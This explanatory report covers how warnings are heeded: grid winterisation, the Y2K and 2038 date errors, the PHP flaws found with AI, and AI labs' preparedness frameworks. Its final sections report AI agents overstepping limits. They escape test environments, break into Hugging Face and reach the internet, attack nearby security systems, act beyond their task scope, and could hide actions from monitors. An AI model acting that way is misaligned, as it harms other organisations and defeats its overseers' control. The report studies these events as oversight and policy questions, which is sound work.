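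In June 2021 Texas passed a law requiring power plants and essential gas sites to prepare for winter, with fines of up to $1 million a day, and ERCOT began inspecting plants. The national investigators also recommended stronger rules. According to BIC Magazine, these would require owners to identify the components that cold can disable, design plants for specified temperatures, and allow for wind and rain. NERC's first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023, and it has since tightened them. Industry leaders had less excuse to call the 2021 freeze a freak event, because it was the fourth time in ten years that cold had threatened the power supply in some part of the country (Utility Dive, 2021).

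The Texas grid has since come through several freezes without ordered blackouts. In December 2022 a storm forced power companies in Tennessee and the Carolinas to cut off customers, while ERCOT met what was then a record winter demand. In February 2025 demand reached about 80,500 megawatts, more than the roughly 76,800 that ERCOT estimates customers would have used in 2021 if it had been able to supply them.

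These results are encouraging, but none of the later freezes was as cold for as long across the whole state as the one in 2021. Texas had also added large amounts of solar power and batteries, and ERCOT had begun to keep more plants in reserve. Winter protection probably contributed, but another freeze as severe as 2021's would test it much better.

### Repairs that ran out in 2020

Some Year 2000 repairs only postponed the failure. Programmers who used windowing, which guesses the century from a cut-off year, sometimes chose 20 as the cut-off. Their programs read 19 as 2019 but 20 as 1920. In 1999, a cut-off twenty years away seemed safe because these programmers, like those in the 1960s, expected their systems to be gone by then.

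In January 2020, some cash registers in Poland stopped working, a wrestling video game crashed when players started it, and New Scientist reported that a utility company had produced bills dated 1920. Parking meters across New York City refused credit cards, and workers had to visit about 14,000 meters to correct them.

The evidence is mixed on whether all of these were failed Year 2000 repairs, as commentators often describe them. The meters' supplier blamed a software setting that expired at the end of 2019. Splunk, a company that sells software for searching computer records, warned customers that its program would misread two-digit years from 2020, but the company was founded in 2003, so its programmers had made a similar mistake in new software. A program that failed on 1 January 2020 therefore had a date limit, but that limit was not necessarily added as a repair in the 1990s.

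There is no list of the windowed programs that were still running in 2020, so nobody can calculate what share failed. The consequences seem to have been minor, partly because programmers had chosen different cut-off years, which spread the failures out. More failures are due as the later cut-off years arrive.

### The Year 2038 error

The 2038 error comes from the way computers store negative numbers. A signed number uses its first binary digit to show whether it is negative. In a four-digit signed binary number, 0111 means 7, and adding 1 changes it to 1000, which means −8. The same thing happens in a signed 32-bit count of seconds, but at a much larger number.

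Such a count can reach at most 24,855 days, 3 hours, 14 minutes and 7 seconds, so one that began at the start of 1970 runs out at 03:14:07 Greenwich time on 19 January 2038. One second later, the count becomes negative, and a computer reads it as 20:45:52 on 13 December 1901.

Programs that calculate future dates can fail years before a date limit arrives. In May 2006, some websites running the program AOLserver crashed because their managers had set a time limit of one billion seconds, almost 32 years, to mean "never". Adding that to the current time had begun to give dates past the 2038 limit.

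Engineers have repaired most of the main operating systems by switching to a 64-bit count, but some software that runs on them still has the limit.

| System | State of the repair |
|---|---|
| Linux on 64-bit computers | Has always used a 64-bit count |
| Linux on 32-bit computers | Core ready since 2020, but programs need rebuilding |
| Debian 13 (August 2025) | Repaired, except the version for old 32-bit PCs |
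| Windows | Uses its own 64-bit count from 1601, though some programs use the 32-bit one |
| MySQL, a common database | One of its date formats still ends in January 2038 |

Debian did not repair its old PC version because people mainly use it to run existing programs, which the repair would break. MariaDB, a database descended from MySQL, received a quicker repair in 2024. It now reads the same 32 bits as a number that cannot be negative, which postpones the limit to February 2106. Like windowing, this leaves the stored data unchanged.

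The remaining risk lies mainly in embedded computers, such as those in industrial controllers, cars, medical equipment and building systems. Many of their owners do not know how the equipment counts time, and some makers no longer supply updates. The wrong year may not affect a computer that only measures short intervals, but a computer that checks security certificates may reject them all as not yet valid if its clock reads 1901, and so fail to connect to anything. Nobody has a reliable count of the devices in each group.

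Attackers may be able to trigger the date error before 2038, because many devices accept the time from a network or a satellite signal. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned about a device that monitors fuel tanks at filling stations. Someone who set its clock past the limit could stop it from working properly. Treating the date error as a security flaw gives owners a reason to repair it now, and lets them use the existing system for reporting and fixing such flaws.

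Two security researchers, Trey Darley and Pedro Umbelino, started the Epochalypse Project in 2025 to encourage testing and share results. Otherwise, the work is left to separate groups of programmers and manufacturers. No government seems to have appointed a coordinator like Koskinen, and nobody has the power to demand an inventory. Leaving the work to separate groups has worked well for free operating systems, whose developers can read and change one another's code, but it is much less promising for a lift controller whose owner cannot see its code.

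It is too early to know from the 2038 case whether early repair succeeds, but researchers still have time to set up a comparison in advance, which the Year 2000 debate lacked. They could choose a sample of devices now, record which ones nobody has repaired, and set some of their clocks forward. After January 2038, they could compare the test results with what happened.

### Why can't anyone calculate a success rate?

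The ozone treaty's success and the failure in Texas don't show how often people heed a warning in time, because both cases are famous for how they turned out. Few people outside the power industry would remember the 2011 recommendations if the plants had followed them and the power had stayed on in 2021.

People quickly forget repairs that attract little notice. GPS satellites broadcast the week as a 10-bit number, which returns to zero every 1,024 weeks. When this happened in April 2019, most receivers kept working because their makers had prepared. But New York City's wireless network, which carried signals for traffic lights and police equipment, failed for about ten days. Even people who depend on GPS every day may never have heard of the problem or the repair.

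Warnings about harmless faults leave even less trace if nobody acts on them. Other warnings are never tested. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston warned that exhaust from a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners could severely damage the ozone layer, but airlines flew only 14 Concordes, mainly because the planes cost so much to run.

The missing cases can change the answer a lot. Suppose a history book describes ten disasters that followed ignored warnings and ten celebrated repairs, for an apparent success rate of 50 percent. If the book includes every disaster but only one in a hundred successful repairs, there were 1,000 such repairs and the rate is 99 percent. If it includes every repair but half of them fixed faults that would have done no harm, only five repairs prevented a disaster and the rate is 33 percent. Adding more famous cases would not settle which figure is closest, because authors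 would choose the new cases in the same way.

A fair calculation needs a list of faults made before the outcomes were known. Aviation comes closest to having one. When the US regulator finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues a numbered order to repair it, whether or not the condition has caused a crash. Researchers can trace what happened after every order, including the uneventful cases. But airlines must obey these orders, so there are very few unrepaired aircraft to compare with the repaired ones.

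## How are software flaws found by AI repaired before attackers use them?

Security researchers keep a public list of software flaws, each with a CVE number so that everyone repairing a flaw can refer to it the same way. Unlike the aviation regulator's numbered orders, the list doesn't oblige most owners to act. The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (2026) quotes the researcher Jerry Gamblin, who calculated that the first 100,000 numbers took eighteen and a half years, up to April 2018. In 2026 the list grew by another 100,000 in 322 days.

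AI has made searching software for flaws much faster, although there is also more software to search. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a 23-year-old flaw that the company's models found in OpenBSD, an operating system. Attackers will soon have similar models. Nobody can list the undiscovered flaws, but it is easy to foresee that attackers may find flaws faster than owners can repair them.

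### The defender's window

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the incident previewed what typical attackers would soon be able to do. OpenAI had given its strongest security tools only to trusted defenders, but other companies had since released models that anyone could download, with hacking abilities only a few months behind. The defender's window is the time before attackers catch up.

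Let f be the time defenders take to find a flaw, r the time to write and test a repair, d the time owners take to install it, and a the time until attackers can use the same flaw. Defenders finish in time if

f + r + d < a.

As with Mosca's rule for encryption, nobody can know the deadline in advance, which here is a, the time until attackers use the flaw. Suppose a is 120 days, and defenders need 60 days to find the flaw, 70 to repair it and 60 to install the repair. They finish 70 days late. If AI cuts the search to 10 days and nothing else changes, they still finish 20 days late.

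Publishing a repair can also shorten the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, since they can compare the old program with the new one to see what changed. This is why developers use coordinated disclosure, keeping a flaw private until a repair is ready and then announcing both together. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI predicted that the practice would become necessary as AI systems improved. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) set rules for reporting flaws that its staff or AI tools found in other people's software.

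Brockman used an OpenAI product to find and fix weaknesses in his personal website. It took about 15 minutes to list 13 weaknesses, many of them probably harmless on their own, and about an hour to fix them. But he owned the whole site and could change anything on it, which few other owners can do.

OpenAI also sells the kind of tool it recommends. Brockman advised companies to give their security teams an AI agent and named OpenAI's products, though he added that competitors' tools would also work. Critics can fairly object that laboratories are offering to repair a danger they helped to create. Brockman replied that developers around the world are building such models, so old flaws will become easier to find whatever OpenAI does. That is a good reason to use the models for defence once they exist, but a weaker one for building them quickly, because if other developers stay a few months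 behind the leading laboratories, faster progress by the leaders may also give attackers capable models sooner.

### Who checks the findings and writes the repairs?

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving a select group of defenders access to its Claude Mythos Preview model instead of releasing it to the public. The group included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* compares this approach with OpenAI's. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Professional reviewers checked the worst ones before Anthropic reported them to the developers responsible, who had to complete the repairs. At the launch, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, partly because Anthropic had only recently begun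 to report them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of security updates caused by discoveries like these. The warning concerns d in the formula. An organisation that tests and installs a few urgent updates a year may not have the staff to install one every week.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which began on 22 June 2026, focuses on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. The people who look after this software, called maintainers, are often volunteers. The first projects included the Python programming language and cURL, which other programs use to transfer data. OpenAI supplies the models and some free access to its products, while the security company Trail of Bits gives each selected project one engineer for a week. Trail of Bits engineers reproduce each suspected flaw by hand before reporting it, and also write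 repairs. Maintainers decide which repairs to accept and when to announce them.

According to OpenAI, by the launch of Patch the Planet, engineers working on 19 projects had identified hundreds of security issues and had dozens of repairs accepted. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) gave a smaller public count of 64 proposed code changes and 51 reported issues, which excluded several projects that receive reports privately. Maintainers had fixed and closed 19 of the reported issues. Some of the code changes were general improvements, such as an automatic security check for python.org. None of these figures shows how many users had installed the repairs.

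OpenAI acknowledges that its models produce many false alarms. Techzine describes maintainers as inundated with AI-generated fixes, most of them useless. The developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, published 15 flaws between July and October 2026 while also dealing with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Having engineers check each finding first is a sensible response, but it helps only with the programme's own reports, and anyone else can still send maintainers unchecked AI output.

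Mozilla seems to have repaired a flaw in its Firefox browser just in time. OpenAI staff found the flaw during a safety test, and Mozilla fixed it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams entered to attack Firefox withdrew, and nobody broke into it at the contest. OpenAI says the repair prompted the withdrawals. If so, several teams had probably been relying on that flaw, and a criminal could have found it too.

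### How did the PHP fault become urgent?

PHP runs roughly 70 percent of websites, so a serious flaw in its core affects a large part of the internet. In 2024 it had its first outside security audit in several years. The Sovereign Tech Agency commissioned the audit and the security firm Quarkslab carried it out, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing problems the audit had found, a developer working for the foundation noticed signs of another fault, in how PHP handles running out of memory. The foundation described this in a statement of 21 October 2026, summarised in @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026).

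Nobody then knew how an attacker could use the fault to take over a server, and every proposed repair risked breaking existing websites, giving attackers a new way to crash them, or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team made decisions by consensus and, in the foundation's words, "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice". Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work stalled and restarted over many months. The foundation has since called this an organisational failure.

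In May 2026 the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a new security team, paid for by a grant from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security. The foundation also asked the security company Calif to examine PHP through OpenAI's programme. Calif started on 30 July. On 11 August one of its researchers, known as Ryan A., reported that an attacker could use a fault in PHP to run programs on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day. The security company Wiz reported another route of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported one more on 18 September.

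News reports differ on who deserves credit. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) emphasises OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes a consultant who dated the earlier bug to 2004 and said a human had decided where to look. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, credits Calif with finding both flaws and OpenAI and Wiz with verifying them.

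According to statements from the PHP Foundation and OpenAI, a PHP developer noticed the first flaw in 2024. Calif, using GPT-5.6 Sol, showed in August 2026 that it was dangerous, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause. Wiz found and reported both that flaw and a second, related one without Calif's help, according to OpenAI's account in Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). AI therefore helped researchers determine in less than two weeks whether a two-year-old concern was serious, but it did not discover the first flaw.

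Tom's Hardware objected that the flaws might never have been exploitable without AI, and so were effectively harmless. Joseph Perry, a security consultant, gave a good reason to doubt that they would have stayed harmless. He told IT Brew's *Massive PHP flaw highlights cybersecurity challenges in the AI era* that if only time and complexity had protected PHP, an attacker could now overcome both by paying for computing power. Three teams had found the first flaw within four weeks of the start of Calif's audit, which suggests an attacker could have found it too.

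GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, according to Brockman. Calif's researchers may have had fewer restrictions than ordinary users, and the investigation also used more tightly controlled tools, including Claude Mythos. Even so, the case is a reason to doubt that laboratories can keep such discoveries from attackers just by limiting access to their strongest models.

### Two months of secrecy

Calif took 12 days to find a way to exploit the fault, and the PHP developers took another 71 to produce and release the repair. The foundation made the repair its top priority from 11 August. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the foundation had one full-time employee, its executive director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. Some of them eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. A week of help from a Trail of Bits engineer is useful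 to a small project, but a repair like this needs people who know the code well and can work on it for months.

MeriTalk reported that PHP's maintainers led the work, while OpenAI, Wiz and Cloudflare helped with research and testing. OpenAI and its partners also informed American and foreign government agencies. Companies that distribute PHP received the repair early so that they could prepare their own versions. The developers planned to publish the repair at 14:00 GMT on 22 October, but the secret got out before then.

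| Date and time (Greenwich) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to use the flaws against one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread online, with false details about their severity and the release time |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP confirms that a repair is coming and brings it forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack, and copies spread after it deletes the original |
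| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard releases software containing the repair |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Official release time |

The times for 20 and 21 October come from the PHP Foundation's statement, as reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). The foundation criticized Chainguard in particular, because attackers could study the repair for more than six hours before most users could install it.

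Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but defended the decision. He told Politico that attackers were already using the flaws, according to Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*. Others disputed this, and Barron said nobody had reported an attack before the repair came out. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) later described the attempt Amazon had recorded on 17 October. This partly supports Lorenc's claim, since it means at least one outsider knew about the flaws before the leaks. But an attempt against a decoy doesn't show that attackers had broken into real websites, and Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws.

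Telling more organisations about a flaw before it is announced protects more people but makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with ten recipients and 40 percent with fifty. Large companies are likely to be among the first to hear, because they distribute software or protect many websites. Telling them early can also help owners of small websites, if their hosting company or security provider prepares a defence for them. Owners without such a provider have to wait for the public announcement, when attackers also hear about the flaw.

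On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a five-stage procedure for similar cases:

1. Developers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build and test a repair, using AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to protect others get a head start.
3. Governments join the preparations.
4. Maintainers tell more distributors and operators once the plans are settled.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps owners to install the repair.

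Maintainers would decide which organisations to warn early, based on whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. OpenAI says the same criteria would apply to all comparable organisations. It has also committed $1 billion to subsidise access to its security tools, with a focus on essential services that have few security staff. This partly answers the complaint that private access favours large firms, although OpenAI still chooses who can use its most capable tools. The plan would not have prevented Calif's mistake or forced Chainguard to wait. OpenAI is still asking maintainers how long the secrecy should last and how widely to share a warning.

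### How many servers got the repair?

Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October while their owners prepared to install the repair. They included the Metropolitan Police's site, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the website that carried its advice on the problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised owners who could not install the repair to disconnect their systems, a contingency measure that did not fix the flaw.

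The security company Censys tracked the repair by scanning the internet for services that run PHP. Cybernews reported that nearly a week after the release, about 11.2 million services were running a repaired version and 32.5 million were still vulnerable. Censys could not see the version of more than 60 million others. Owners updated roughly 4.3 million services on each of 22 and 23 October. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*, titled after the nickname for the two flaws, reported that Censys saw only about 346,000 more updated in the 24 hours to the morning of 26 October.

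How far the repair had spread depended heavily on the version of PHP.

| PHP version | Share of services repaired by 26 October |
|---|---|
| 8.5 | Nearly 75 percent |
| 8.4 | About 64 percent |
| 8.2 and 8.3 | Just under half of each |
| 8.1 and older | No official release |

Among services on the supported versions, well over half had the repair within a week. That is fast, given that many owners have to check that an update won't break their website. But about 24 million services, more than half of those that revealed a version, ran PHP 8.1 or older. The most common version overall was 7.4.33, which PHP's developers had stopped supporting about four years earlier.

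PHP's *News Archive* (2026) explains that the developers made an exception and published source code to repair versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. Owners had to build the software themselves or get a repaired copy from a supplier. OpenAI has asked whether governments and operators should be allowed to use a flaw to repair their own machines if they can no longer log in to them, since some equipment may have no other way to be updated.

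On 30 October Censys counted 29.6 million vulnerable services, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). In mid-November more than half of the about 50 million servers originally exposed still lacked the repair, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). These counts probably overstate the danger among services that reveal their version, because some Linux distributors repair the flaws without changing the version number. They also count services rather than computers, and one computer can run several services.

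### Did attackers use the flaws?

Attackers started trying to use the flaws almost at once. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by the morning of 26 October, decoy systems run by a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that day that attackers were using the flaws, and required federal agencies, unlike most website owners, to protect their systems by 29 October.

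Confirmed break-ins were much rarer than attempts. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that attackers had used PHP2Shell to enter a European government's systems, but withdrew the report because it could not confirm how they had got in. Entrevue reported that hackers linked to China had taken control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. In November, Cybernews described dozens of compromised firewalls and a breach of a network affiliated with the US government. Investigators also suspected Chinese hackers of carrying out the network breach.

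Some of the attacked products were meant to protect other computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported attacks on Check Point's security gateways from 30 October, some of which installed destructive tools. Attackers also targeted Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administrative pages were open to the internet. An owner of such a device might not know that it contained PHP, so a list of the organisation's websites would have missed it.

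About three weeks after the release, ITPro found reports of millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Some experts thought people had exaggerated the threat, but others could reply that the repair had prevented the worst. The services that remained vulnerable offer a way to test both claims, as unrepaired systems did after 2000. Tens of millions of these services stayed online without any sign of mass attacks, and the repair can't explain this because they didn't have it. This supports the view that the flaws were hard to use against ordinary websites. Researchers at the security company Tenable thought so too, because attackers had to adapt each attack to the server they were targeting.

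This evidence is weaker than it was for the date error because an attacker can choose when to act and may hide a successful break-in for months. The tools may also improve. According to a security executive quoted by SC Media, Trail of Bits has a private method that works against PHP with its standard settings. If so, there may have been no mass attacks partly because few people have such a method.

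On 19 November, 29 days after the emergency release, PHP's developers fixed 18 more flaws. Seven were critical, and the security company Depthfirst had found one of those seven with AI. All seven required unusual settings or conditions, so they were less urgent than the two fixed in October. But an organisation that took a month to install the first repair had to start again as soon as it finished. PHP 8.2 will receive no security fixes after 31 December 2026, so even owners who repaired that version in October will soon have to replace it.

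## What preparedness programmes exist for catastrophic AI risk, and have they held?

Programmes to patch software deal with one flaw at a time, but AI companies and governments also have plans for two main types of much larger harm. In mass-casualty misuse, someone uses an AI system to kill many people, for instance by getting its help to make a biological weapon. In loss of human control, an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it.

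People disagree about how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the word only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. California's law on advanced AI sets a lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

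### How a trigger commitment works

Under a trigger commitment, an AI company names a dangerous ability, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon, tests its new models for it, and promises stricter safeguards for any model that has it. If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays the model's release or stops developing it. The precautions are tied to test results rather than dates because nobody knows when an AI system will gain such an ability.

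Anthropic published a frontier AI safety policy in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Many of them include conditions for halting development and a promise to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate them.

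Underestimating a model matters because safeguards take time to build. Suppose models' skill at a dangerous task doubles every four months and the safeguards take eight months to build. Skill will double twice in that time, so a company must start when its models have a quarter of the dangerous level of skill. If its test detects only half of a model's skill, the company will start four months late.

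The method has worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic activated safeguards meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. They include programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous ones. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop these safeguards.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it also promises safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

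A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new type of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but its training data may have included some of the answers. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that developers had disclosed more recently. In that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser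 and operating system. It produced one attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model to get this rating. The company seems to have erred on the side of caution, because the attacks it described involved a browser and an operating system, while the first condition for the rating refers to "many" systems.

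OpenAI added safeguards without waiting for certainty. From 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used software tools inside the company. It kept much of its research paused until staff could move it to more secure computers, and delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. The public release began on 3 September, but only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced hacking work.

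Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra, and smaller training runs continued under tighter controls. But the framework's general rule requires adequate safeguards during development, and a company could meet that without stopping everything. The word "sufficiently" makes compliance hard to judge, because OpenAI defined the dangerous ability in some detail but set no comparable measure of how much risk may remain. Its own leaders decide when the safeguards are good enough.

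Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test that used tricks to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Astra also has other defences, including programs that detect misuse, so the chance of getting useful help should be lower.

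OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack nearby security systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but a model that tries about 3 percent of the time could still make no attempt in even 100 tests, and that rate would matter if millions of people may use the model.

### The pauses of 2026

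OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 after AI agents got past the limits of their test environments and, in some cases, broke into other organisations' computers.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
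| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons. Anthropic described its own pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

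The trigger commitments only partly explain these pauses. OpenAI attributed its two-week pause to the July break-in at Hugging Face, and cited both the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down in August. The agents in the break-in ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had rated neither model Critical, so the framework's extra rule about safeguards during development did not yet apply. The harm came from internal testing, but below the Critical level the framework's main commitment concerned public release.

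OpenAI already had better safeguards than its researchers were using. It believes the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the break-in. Its monitoring of internal work had focused on the activities it considered riskiest and left out some training and testing in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company needs to go beyond the current framework. A later statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), covers research, internal use and public release separately.

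OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out of its test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults before it resumed training. Engineers had looked for date faults in a similar way, by setting clocks forward.

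The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than the short pauses, because OpenAI gave up a planned product launch. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to its earlier report that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI found this in internal tests before any customer had the model. But the decision was based on how the model behaved, and OpenAI could have judged the same results differently.

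OpenAI has since proposed a way to make such judgements easier to examine. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in late September that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases like those nuclear plant operators write, which set out the evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that the argument would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for nuclear plants.

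### Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause?

Anthropic had already given up its promise to pause when it paused in the summer. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy matched each level of ability with the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not provide them. In February 2026, Firstpost reported, Anthropic told Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by" this commitment, citing competition and the lack of effective regulation.

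Part of the problem was that the tests did not give clear answers. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a beginner could make a weapon with a model's help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a trial finishes, more powerful models are available.

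Another problem was that Anthropic had left most of the safeguards for later levels undefined in 2023, hoping to define them later and to have governments' help by then. Governments moved more slowly than it had hoped. Anthropic also cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. RAND considered the report's highest level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

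Anthropic's July 2026 policy also argues that if one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the stricter measures in some circumstances, if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The company also publishes goals, grades its own progress towards them, and issues a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

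In the earlier game of two firms that exchange data, one firm's promise could lead the other to repair only when repair was cheap. Anthropic could afford the 2025 safeguards alone, and some other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic now expects later safeguards to be too expensive, or impossible, for one company. If it is right, a promise to adopt them alone would probably not have persuaded competitors to do the same, though it would still have limited the risk from Anthropic's own models.

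The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it judged to be reasonable. That description is fair. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for refusing to do that. But a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before it faced that situation.

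The timing of outside review has a similar weakness, since the obligation begins when the reviewers' job has become hardest. Anthropic must get an outside expert to review its risk reports once its models are "highly capable". Models can qualify if they could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast as before. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems may be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, and may be able to manipulate it. The company is already testing outside review, before the requirement applies.

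### Who checks the companies?

Outside testers depend on the companies for access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed these conditions at the top of its report.

In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

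Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo has six people for four months and Transluce has six weeks. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and the company limits which staff they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI calls this a first phase and expects longer engagements later.

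The terms give the evaluators some protection. Apollo says that OpenAI can remove confidential information from its reports, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The larger gap is that, according to Zvi, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so outsiders still have to rely mainly on the company's account.

Many developers promise less than Anthropic and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, gave Anthropic the highest grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Even if Anthropic and OpenAI kept all their promises, that would not protect anyone from a dangerous model built elsewhere.

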